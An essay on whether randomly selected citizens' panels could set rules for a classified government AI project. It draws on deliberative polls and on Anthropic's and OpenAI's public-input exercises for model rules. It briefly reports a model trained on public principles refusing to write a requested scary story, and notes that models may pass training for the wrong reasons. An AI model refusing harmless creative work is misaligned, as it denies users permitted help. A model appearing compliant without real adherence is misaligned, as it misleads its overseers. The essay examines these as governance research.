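# Citizens' panels on AI and whether they can work around classified information

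## What citizens' panels are and what secrecy would keep from them

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen to resemble the population. Organisers inform them about a question and ask for their considered judgement. The best-known kinds are the citizens' assembly, the citizens' jury and the deliberative poll. Choosing decision-makers by lot goes back to ancient Athens, and it has been growing more common again since about 2010. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) counts the Irish mini-publics on same-sex marriage, abortion and gender equality among the prominent modern examples. The OECD (2023), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, lists more than 600 cases in its public database.

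Citizens' panels normally work on questions that members can also research at home. Members could research little about a secret project, meaning a government programme to build advanced AI whose capabilities, methods or plans are largely classified. Suppose a government trains its most capable system at a guarded site. It accepts that officials and engineers should not decide alone what the system is for, so it asks a hundred people drawn by lot to set the rules. They must decide whether the system may carry out a cyberattack without a human approving each step, how much risk of losing control of it is acceptable to stay ahead of a rival state, and who can order a halt. Panel members would ordinarily spend several weekends learning what the system can do before they answered, but in this case the law forbids anyone to tell them.

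### How a mini-public runs

In OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, a study of close to 300 cases, there are 12 models of such bodies, all of which meet for at least one full day and often for much longer. The details vary, but a typical process goes like this:

1. A public authority settles on a question and undertakes to do something with the answer.
2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or households. Most do not reply.
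3. From those who volunteer, the organisers draw the members by a second lottery, which they balance to match the population on traits such as age, sex, region and education. This is sortition. If 30 per cent of adults have a degree, about 30 of 100 seats go to graduates, even if graduates make up half of the volunteers.
4. Members receive a briefing on the subject. In careful processes, people from opposing camps check the briefing material before it goes out.
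5. Members question experts, officials, campaigners and people whom the decision would affect. Often they can ask for witnesses whom the organisers had not thought of.
6. They work through the options in small groups, with a facilitator at each table to keep the confident from taking over.
7. They vote on recommendations, often with a threshold well above half, and publish a report with their reasons. The authority then replies.

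The lottery is meant to earn public trust as well as to produce a balanced sample. The OECD argues in its guidance for public authorities that a panel gains legitimacy because everyone has an equal chance of selection, and that people are more likely to trust a process in which they see ordinary people from all parts of society. Everyone has an equal chance of being invited, but the chances of getting a seat are less equal, because people who never volunteer have none and a volunteer from a group that seldom replies has a much better chance than one from a group that replies often. So a panel can match the population on every trait the organisers balanced and still differ from it on others, such as interest in politics or trust in government.

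A citizens' assembly is the larger kind of panel, often with 40 to 150 people who meet over several days or weekends and write recommendations. A citizens' jury, which is unrelated to a trial jury, usually has 12 to 30 members and considers a narrower question. Organisers do not use the names consistently. South Australia's 2016 citizens' jury on storing nuclear waste, for example, had more than 300 members.

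A deliberative poll produces a set of percentages instead of a joint text. Researchers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them deliberate and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Often a control group answers both surveys without attending, so that the researchers can separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of recent news. The format has a large drawback for a body that is supposed to set rules, because if 64 per cent of participants want "strict limits" on a system, somebody else still has to decide what the limits are.

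### Advice and binding decisions

Almost all mini-publics are advisory. The authority that commissioned the panel may adopt its recommendations, adopt only the convenient ones, or ignore them. Governments can make recommendations harder to ignore by promising a public reply by a fixed date, obliging parliament to hold a debate, or putting a recommendation to the voters. In Ireland, an assembly recommended in a non-binding vote that the constitution be changed on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

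The OECD's *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (2021) covers more lasting arrangements, including standing citizens' assemblies and panels that work with parliamentary committees. Belgium's small German-speaking community has gone furthest in making such bodies permanent. Chwalisz (2019) describes its permanent citizens' council, the first of its kind with a basis in legislation. The council has 24 members, eight of whom are replaced every six months. It chooses up to three issues and gives each to a citizens' assembly of up to 50 people, who meet at least three times over three months. The council also monitors what happens to the recommendations. The law guarantees this procedure, but the elected parliament still decides what to do with the recommendations.

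For a secret project, a panel's decision is binding in the relevant sense if the project must follow it unless a named authority overrides it by a set procedure. This is weaker than a veto, because a president or parliament could still overrule the panel, though they would have to do so deliberately and someone would have to sign the override. It is also much more power than mini-publics usually get, so a binding panel on secret AI would be unusual in both its powers and its subject.

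### Classification, clearance and need to know

Classified information is information that a government restricts by law or order because disclosing it could harm national security. In the United States, a 2009 order by President Obama set three levels according to the damage officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "confidential" for damage, "secret" for serious damage and "top secret" for exceptionally grave damage. Other countries have similar levels. The American order also barred officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders have trouble checking whether officials obey such a rule.

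A security clearance is an official finding, after a background check, that a person may receive classified information up to a given level. Under the American order on classified information, a person also needs a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that an assigned task requires the particular secret. A nuclear engineer with a clearance may not read about spy satellites unless she needs to for her work. The most sensitive programmes limit access further to a list of named people, and the government may decline to acknowledge that some of these programmes exist.

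The need-to-know requirement matters more for a citizens' panel than the background check does, because someone has to define the panel's task before anyone can decide which secrets it requires. If the task is narrow, such as advising on the wording of a policy, members could hold the highest clearance and still see very little. The official who writes the task description therefore has much of the power over what the panel can learn.

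Deeks (2023), in *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, credits American defence and intelligence agencies with publishing AI principles on matters such as reliability, safety and accountability. But Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the National Security Council, found them too general to settle hard cases, such as whether the CIA should use deepfakes to influence a foreign election, how often a language model may make things up before an agency stops relying on it, and whether the United States should give up some uses even if its adversaries will not. Classification, she wrote, makes it impossible to discuss the possible uses in public, and Congress faces the same obstacle.

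### What secrecy takes from each step

Secrecy causes problems from the start, because an authority has to put the panel's question in writing and the wording may hint at something classified. A government that asks citizens whether its AI should be allowed to disable another country's power grid tells that country that it might be able to. A safer question, such as "How should advanced AI serve national security?", is so broad that almost any answer would be consistent with almost anything the government did.

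Secrecy does not affect the lottery itself as long as members see nothing secret. If they are to see secrets, the people drawn must pass a background check before joining, and the balance that the organisers built by quota then depends on who passes and who is willing to be checked.

Balanced evidence is harder to preserve. In an open process, each side can read the other's material and object to it, but in a secret project the people under scrutiny hold the facts and choose which to release. They can mislead the panel with an accurate briefing that leaves out one failed test, even if that test would have changed the vote.

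Governments already issue reports on AI that are partly public and partly classified. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) issued a joint report on Chinese AI models with a public section and a classified annex. The public section includes a finding that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. A citizens' panel could study the public findings and still not know whether the annex strengthens them, qualifies them or concerns something else.

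Secrecy would also limit the choice of witnesses. A panel on hospital closures can hear a manager, a nurse, a campaigner and an outside economist who have all seen the same figures. With a secret project, the people who have seen the figures work for it or under contract to it, and the critics who are freest to speak have not. Members could ask for an independent expert, but the government would decide whether that expert got access. If an engineer had objected to the last test, members would not know to ask for that engineer.

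Suspicion of bias can discredit a panel even when nothing is secret. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* records a perception that the South Australian jury's process was biased, although its question and evidence were public. The state had not convened another citizens' jury since. People who suspect an open panel of bias can check its witness list and briefing papers, but with a secret panel they would have to trust the organisers.

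Secrecy would also deprive small-group discussion of an informal check on what the organisers say. Members of an ordinary assembly go home between weekends, argue with their families, look things up and come back with awkward questions. People who have seen classified material are not allowed to do this, and those who have not can talk freely, but only about hypothetical systems.

A panel can vote in private, but its report needs to be public. Members who relied on secret facts could publish a rule without their reasons for it, or with reasons that officials had edited. The rest of the public, who did not attend and never agreed to let a hundred strangers decide for them, would then have little basis for judging whether the panel decided well.

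Secrecy may do the most harm to follow-up. After an open process, journalists, campaigners and panel members can compare what the authority promised with what it did. But if a panel forbids a secret project to deploy a system before a certain test, outsiders cannot see whether the project ran the test, whether the system passed, or whether someone invoked the override, so a breach could go unnoticed even if the rule is binding.

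### Government AI projects as of December 2026

In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, first recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating so that the project would receive national priority. Neither measure requires secrecy, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests it, because the wartime project to build the atomic bomb was secret from most of the officials who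 paid for it.

The programs the United States has set up since then are mostly public. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and American officials likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. The mission's purpose is different, though. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a national initiative to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", and Huxiu describes a network that joins AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories to speed up research. In July 2026 the department chose 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, from more than 5,000 applications. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297.

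The mission's director, Darío Gil, argues about its budget in public. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that he had been pressing Congress for more funding for months. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reported that he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Genesis also has a national security side. In June, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, announced that it had used AI under the mission to develop a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide (NNSA, 2026).

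The phrase "super intelligence" in an official title does not indicate an AGI programme. In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The "Super Intelligence Force" he announced on 4 October is a task force to coordinate federal efforts (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

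The federal government also hasn't put the private developers under binding safety rules. AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models on 29 September, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) classes it as voluntary. Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The United States has not announced a classified programme to build AGI, so the secret project remains a proposal and a possibility. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no programme exists, since a government would have reasons to keep one quiet. If none exists, there is still time to design a panel before the people running such a programme could resist it.

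### Two designs

One way around the problem is to give the citizens no access to the secrets. They would meet in the open and settle only value parameters, which are choices about aims, limits, priorities and acceptable risk that can be stated without revealing technical or operational secrets. They might decide, for instance, that a human must approve any action likely to kill, or that the project must stop if the estimated chance of losing control passes a certain figure. The project's staff would then apply those choices to facts that the citizens never saw. Briefings, witnesses and reasons could all stay public, but the citizens would be deliberating about a system that nobody in the room could describe.

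The alternative is a cleared panel, made up of citizens from outside government who hold security clearances and see classified material. They could ask what the system did in its last test and get an answer, but they could not repeat it to anyone outside.

Deeks proposed something similar, but with national security officials instead of citizens. The executive branch would train a wide range of officials in the basics of AI, present them with realistic hypothetical uses, and look for consensus with software like Pol.is, which maps where large groups agree and disagree. She anticipated the objection that the government would be policing itself, and answered that a diplomat, a CIA officer, a Pentagon cyber specialist and a Justice Department lawyer see things differently. But they all work for the government, and a cleared citizens' panel would include people who don't.

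## Public input into the written rules for AI models

Two AI companies have asked the public to judge values without showing them any technical secrets. Anthropic in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025 each asked about a thousand people how an AI model should behave, then turned the answers into text meant to guide training. No secrecy law applied to either exercise, so we can't tell from them whether officials on a secret project would follow such a text. But both companies documented who handled people's opinions and what was done to those opinions before they reached a model.

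### Choosing principles by vote

Anthropic ran its experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco non-profit. The company was already training its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had drawn from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe compiling a second list from the public's suggestions and training a model on it.

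A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but it could not balance the sample by race. The researchers also kept only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it, because pilots without that filter had attracted a lot of spam. The filter probably excluded a large part of the public, since only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, but the researchers assumed that it would not bias the sample much.

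Participants used a version of Polis, the software that Deeks suggested for national security officials. It shows people short statements, and they click "agree", "disagree" or "pass". To give people an idea of what to write, the researchers started with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

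The researchers then cut the list to 275 statements. Most of their rules were routine, such as removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because a chatbot of that time had no means of reporting anything. That was sensible in 2023, but it settled a question of values on technical grounds, and the same decision would be wrong for a model that can send email.

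To pick the winners, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. The software sorts participants into groups that vote alike, of which there were two in this case. A statement's score is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. If the figures are 98 and 50 per cent, it scores only 0.49, even if the divided group is much smaller. This scoring stops a large majority from writing the rules alone.

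The researchers had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. They matched the number because they worried that a list of a very different length might not work with the existing training method.

The scoring rule also kept out values on which the groups disagreed. Participants voted on a statement that AI should put the common good above individual preferences, and on another that it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Both failed because the groups split on them, while "AI should be respectful" passed easily. As a result, the public constitution gives little guidance on the conflicts where people most need a decision. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how to trade one principle off against another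 and left that to the model. This would be a serious gap in rules for a secret project, where the hard question might be how much safety to give up for speed.

### How a principle enters training

Participants voted on three similar statements about people with disabilities: that AI should be accessible to them, that it should be adaptable, accessible and flexible to them, and that it should be understanding of them. All three scored high enough to be kept. Three researchers separately decided how to merge duplicates like these, then settled their differences by discussion and combined the three statements into one.

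The training method needs instructions for comparing two answers, so the researchers reworded the merged statement as "Choose the response that is most understanding of, adaptable, accessible ...". This became number 14 of the 75 principles in the public constitution. Anthropic's own 58 principles discouraged discrimination, but none was specifically about accessibility.

The training method is called Constitutional AI, and Anthropic researchers had introduced it in 2022. In outline it works like this:

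1. The model answers a set of prompts, many of which invite harmful answers. It then criticises and rewrites its own answers in the light of principles from the constitution, and the researchers train it on the rewritten versions.
2. The improved model produces pairs of answers to further prompts.
3. A language model receives each pair together with a principle from the list, and picks the answer that fits the principle better.
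4. The researchers use these choices to train a scoring model, which estimates how well any answer would do in such a comparison.
5. They then adjust the chatbot, through reinforcement learning, so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Principle 14 decides some of the comparisons used in training, and these influence the model's behaviour together with thousands of others based on the rest of the list. The finished chatbot doesn't look up the principle when a user mentions a wheelchair. So a public body can control a principle's exact wording but has only limited control over its effect.

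### What the public's list changed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. Any consistent difference between the models should therefore come from the constitutions.

The model trained on the public's list was about as capable as the standard model. It answered 72.3 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 72.4 per cent for the standard model, and 85.6 against 85.2 per cent on a set of school maths problems. It also showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the given facts don't answer a question. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the public list's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. That's plausible, but the two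 lists differed in dozens of ways, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of principle 14.

People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. The models differed slightly on harm, by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. A gap that size means one model would win about 53 comparisons in 100. The paper calls the measure "harmlessness" in its text but "harmfulness" in its results table, so it is unclear which model was rated less harmful.

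A model trained on the public's principles reflected the public's opinions slightly less well than the standard model did. On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion surveys, it scored two or three percentage points lower for every political group. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which fits the participants' request for an impartial chatbot.

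Some effects were probably not what participants had in mind. One of their principles was "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the standard model wrote one and the public model declined. People who agreed that AI shouldn't be scary may well have been thinking of robots taking over, and probably few of them wanted to ban scary stories. The researchers picked such prompts to bring out differences, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often this happened. Still, they illustrate how a short statement of values can go wrong when nobody asks the people who approved it what it should mean in a particular case.

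In March 2024, Anthropic reported in its technical documentation for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to Claude's constitution. It did not adopt the public constitution as a whole.

### OpenAI's study of its Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024. It contains hard rules, which users and developers who build on OpenAI's models cannot override, and defaults, which they can. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company writes the document mainly for people to read and debate. Staff then train models to follow it, using different techniques to teach honesty, tone and safety limits, and test the results against it.

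In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each, under the name "Democratic Inputs to AI", for outside teams to try out democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. In January 2024 it announced its own team to continue the work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

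OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) was the larger study, with just over 1,000 participants from 19 countries, about a third of them from the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. They did not read the Model Spec, and unlike Anthropic's participants, they did not vote on principles.

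Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published some of this material in *CoVal*. One prompt was about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. Participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and they did not want the model to hint that poor people are lazy. Another prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Questions like these show what people want more clearly than a statement such as "AI should be fair", because participants can see what they are approving.

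To compare the public's views with its own rules, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. The Model Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, so a different model might have ranked the answers differently. OpenAI also noted that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how its model interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences rather than what the Model Spec says.

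Staff then had to work out from participants' rankings of answers what rule would satisfy them. A researcher read the responses and proposed changes by hand, while a model separately looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted new wording and tested whether it matched the rankings better. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but reading every response by hand would not work with many more participants.

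### Adopted, refused and deferred

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not show. Their decisions on political persuasion show how much weight they gave the public's view.

One change the company adopted concerned political content for a general audience. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's account of the study, the old text already allowed general persuasive content, and the new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" regardless of topic, politician or party. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains almost the same words. The change makes it clearer that a user can ask for a speech in favour of any candidate, but it doesn't extend the existing permission very far.

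Many participants wanted to go further and let models write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualised political targeting. The October text still rules out, for example, posts meant to stir up anti-government feeling among young people in Britain by playing on their money worries. A large share of participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had no objection in principle but deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards, according to both OwnYourAI and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025).

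There are good reasons for the refusal on political targeting. A participant who ranks four answers sees one persuasive letter, while OpenAI has to consider what happens when anyone can generate millions. OpenAI said the study measured individuals' preferences on specific prompts, without necessarily accounting for such wider effects.

But this also resulted from how the company designed the study. Members of a citizens' assembly would have heard both sides on mass targeting before they voted. OpenAI's participants never got to consider the argument for overruling them, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted it.

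The rule against targeted manipulation is also one that no user or developer can override. OpenAI had said that public proposals were less likely to succeed the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy. This makes sense for a company that worries about catastrophic misuse, but it gave the public the least influence over the rules with the most force. A binding panel on a secret project would need to have the most influence over those rules.

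### Surveys or deliberation

Neither exercise was a mini-public in the full sense. Huang and colleagues describe Polis as a platform for online deliberation, but participants could vote on each other's ideas without being able to reply, question a witness or try to change anyone's mind, so "crowd-written survey" is probably the fairest description. The researchers listed deliberation between participants among the improvements they wanted, and thought it might produce a more reflective result.

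OpenAI's study was also a survey, though a demanding one, since participants had to give reasons, but they gave these only to the company. Hitzig and colleagues note that when participants wrote their own criteria, no other participant saw or rated those criteria. In Meta's forums with Stanford University, by contrast, participants discussed AI with each other in small groups.

The participants did not discuss their criteria with one another, so apparent conflicts went unresolved. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid moral or religious commentary and another was to explain the Islamic context. In an assembly, the people who wrote these could have found out whether they really disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues instead used a language model and human reviewers to reduce each set of criteria to four or fewer that were popular and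 compatible. They warned that the shortened sets often reflect the dominant views among the participants.

They also checked how well the criteria predicted people's choices, in a follow-up with 982 people, 685 of them from the original study. A given person preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The criteria predicted the group's average ranking better, with about 75 per cent of comparisons correct. So a text built from many people's views can describe the group fairly well and still be a poor guide to what any one member wants. Discussion might narrow that difference or only make it clearer, and neither company's study could test which.

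### What the companies did next

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with a much longer document. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that the company wanted to teach its chatbot how to think as well as what to do. The new constitution is 84 pages long and addressed chiefly to Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses it to produce artificial training data and to rank answers.

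Anthropic staff wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Its credits list five people at Anthropic, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and include thanks to colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 15 named outsiders, two of them Catholic clergy: a pastor with a master's degree in computer science and maths, and a bishop with a background in moral theology. A company might consult such people for their expertise, but a lottery would be unlikely to select them. Staff may have applied what they learned in 2023, but the credits do not mention a public vote.

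The new format also makes public input harder to trace. Anyone could check whether the old list included a one-sentence principle from the 2023 vote. The new document is 84 pages of connected reasoning, so a public preference might change the emphasis of a paragraph without appearing in any specific sentence.

OpenAI has kept public input as one influence among several. In January 2026 it published the participants' criteria as a research release, with a notice that the examples represented participants' views and not the company's. In March 2026 OpenAI said that anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, that dozens of staff have written parts of the text, and that a group from across the company gives final approval. It mentioned "collective alignment" as a public feedback mechanism it was investing in, but gave the public no vote.

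Changing the written rules does not guarantee a change in the model either. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six companies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent for adherence to Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent and did worse on some important rules, including the one on political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, and OpenAI reported broad improvement over time in its own tests. It also said some gap would remain because training lags behind the rules and cannot cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Outsiders could audit these models because the rules were published and anyone could use the models.

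### Who controlled the result

Participants in both exercises didn't need technical secrets, such as a model's size or training data, to decide whether it should give both sides of an argument or write campaign letters. This gives some support to the idea of deliberating on values alone. But the questions were about chatbots, which many participants could have tried at home, and OpenAI's participants also saw actual answers. Huang and colleagues thought that examples of model behaviour would have helped their participants connect abstract principles with results. A secret project might not be able to provide such examples.

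The companies also controlled much of what happened around the votes. OpenAI selected every prompt, so participants could influence only the subjects it raised. Anthropic's participants could write their own statements, but the researchers decided which ones were relevant. Both exercises were about how a chatbot should talk to its users. Neither addressed whether the company should build a more powerful model, or who should be able to stop it. Huang and colleagues stated that their work did not cover organisational or governance decisions.

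Both companies could also ignore the outcome or change the rules again later. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the 2026 document, argues that it is too soon to make the constitution difficult to amend, because it is an early draft on extremely hard questions. That is reasonable for a text that may contain mistakes, but it also means that the company can drop a principle that came from the public whenever it wants.

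How participants' answers are turned into rules may matter as much as the final decision, though it is easier to overlook. Anthropic's researchers changed the wording of the statements as little as they could and published both the originals and the finished principles so others could compare them. OpenAI had to do more interpretation because it derived general rules from rankings of particular answers. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, so people whose rankings led to a new sentence in the Model Spec had no chance to say whether it was what they meant.

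## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies on AI policy

In deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, participants defend their opinions to people who disagree, which participants in the Anthropic and OpenAI studies never had to do. Organisers have held both on AI since 2023. The results give some idea of how much public views on AI depend on what people learn about it. That matters for a secret project because officials would control most of what a panel could learn.

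### Polls for the companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta have run a series of polls called Community Forums. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). They rated 38 proposals before and after the discussions, on matters such as whether a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot and whether it may use emotional cues. A 2024 forum on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user, drew participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey.

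In each poll, an advisory committee checks a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals by video in small groups, where software manages the speaking queue, prompts people who have said little and intervenes if someone is uncivil. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method for several companies at once, in what it called the Industry-Wide Forum. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved, and 503 people from India and the United States deliberated on AI agents. Academics and non-profits checked the briefing and supplied some of the experts. One of the non-profits was the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in 2023.

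Participants favoured agents for low-risk and repetitive tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), people in both countries also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it rather than guessing from their location or language.

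A public panel could set an approval rule like this for a secret project, since participants asked for it without needing to know how any particular agent worked. The project's staff would still have to decide which actions were risky enough to need approval.

### How opinions moved

In the same month, 319 Americans took part in a separate Meta forum on AI glasses, which can process and record the wearer's surroundings. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in detail. On four of the proposals, opinions shifted as follows (in per cent, before and after deliberation):

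| Proposal | Support | Oppose | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always process the surroundings and decide alone when to record | 18.2 → 16.0 | 54.7 → 72.7 | 13.3 → 3.9 |
| There should be no rules on using them in public | 35.8 → 24.3 | 47.9 → 64.5 | 8.3 → 0.4 |
| Workplaces and schools should decide how people use them there | 62.7 → 80.4 | 20.6 → 8.5 | 6.7 → 1.7 |
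| People should decide for themselves how to use them in public | 59.2 → 67.9 | 19.0 → 17.9 | 10.7 → 1.7 |

The rest placed themselves in the middle.

Opposition to glasses that start recording on their own rose by 18 points, but support fell by only about two. Most of the net increase came from people who had been undecided or in the middle, so on this question deliberation mainly helped people form an opinion. The proposal to have no rules in public, by contrast, lost almost a third of its supporters. Support for the last proposal rose by nearly nine points, but its average rating rose only from 6.8 to 7.1, which could be due to chance. The support column alone would therefore lead readers to overestimate how many people changed their minds.

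People also became more positive about AI in general. Between 2023 and 2025 the lab asked ten national samples whether AI had a positive effect on their lives, and the share who thought so rose during every event, by about one percentage point in South Africa and about 12 in Turkey and India. But this did not make participants more permissive. During the glasses forum, the Americans grew more positive about AI and also turned against having no rules. In the 2023 forum, the statement about AI that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data.

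Such judgements also seem to go out of date quickly. Among American participants, the share who saw a positive effect rose during deliberation from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in 2023, and from 38.2 to 47.2 per cent in 2025. The 2025 participants were therefore less positive after deliberating than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. These were different people, but opinion seems to have changed more over the two years than it did during the discussions. If a secret project kept citing a panel's vote for years, it might be following opinions the public no longer held.

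### What a control group can rule out

Besides filtering out the effect of news, a control group shows whether merely answering the same survey twice changes people's opinions. The 2023 forum's control group had 1,108 members. Researchers estimate the effect of the event by subtraction:

effect = change among participants − change among controls

If opposition to a proposal rose by 18 points among participants and by three among controls, the researchers would attribute 15 points of the rise to the event. The table above shows the changes among participants without subtracting the changes among controls.

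The comparison is weaker if different kinds of people drop out of the two groups. In 2023 the organisers divided volunteers between the forum and the control group. Only 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74 per cent of the controls completed the final survey. Deliberating for a weekend takes more commitment than completing a survey, and people willing to do it may also be more willing to change their minds. Subtracting one group's change in opinion from the other's corrects for differences in their initial views but not for differences in their willingness to change them.

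Control groups also do not protect against a slanted briefing. If organisers left out the best argument against a product, participants might become more favourable to it while the control group's views stayed the same. The researchers would then correctly conclude that the event had changed people's minds. Only the people who vet the briefing can prevent this, and on a secret project they would need access to the facts it might omit.

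The glasses forum gave participants a chatbot that could answer questions only from the briefing materials, and 56.5 per cent of them used it. A similar chatbot for a panel on a secret project would be unable to answer questions about anything the briefing left out.

### A poll on Colorado's AI law

The lab also asked the public about a real statute, a 2024 Colorado law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, medical treatment or other necessities. Organisations using such a system for an important decision had to notify the people affected beforehand and explain afterwards how they reached it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

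Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on the law's proposals in October 2025. The national control group had 273 members and the Colorado control group had 67. The topics included AI at work, in healthcare and in housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use AI.

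The sample from Colorado, the state with the power to change the law, had only 52 people. For a result near 50 per cent, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 14 points, compared with about seven for a sample of 202. A view held by 60 per cent of the Coloradans sampled could easily have been a minority view in the state as a whole.

The state was rewriting the law separately from the poll. Legislators had already postponed it, and the governor convened a working group in the same month as the poll. The group met in private, and business and technology interests were often on the opposite side from civil rights and labour organisations, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). The group unanimously agreed on a new framework. In May 2026 the legislature passed a bill that repealed significant parts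 of the original law and delayed it again, as the privacy organisation EPIC reported in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

The working group had two advantages over the poll. Its members represented organisations that could block a bill, and it produced a framework that legislators could turn into law. The poll produced ratings of proposals in a law that was about to change. Citizens advising a secret project would be at the same disadvantage if contractors and agencies negotiated its rules elsewhere.

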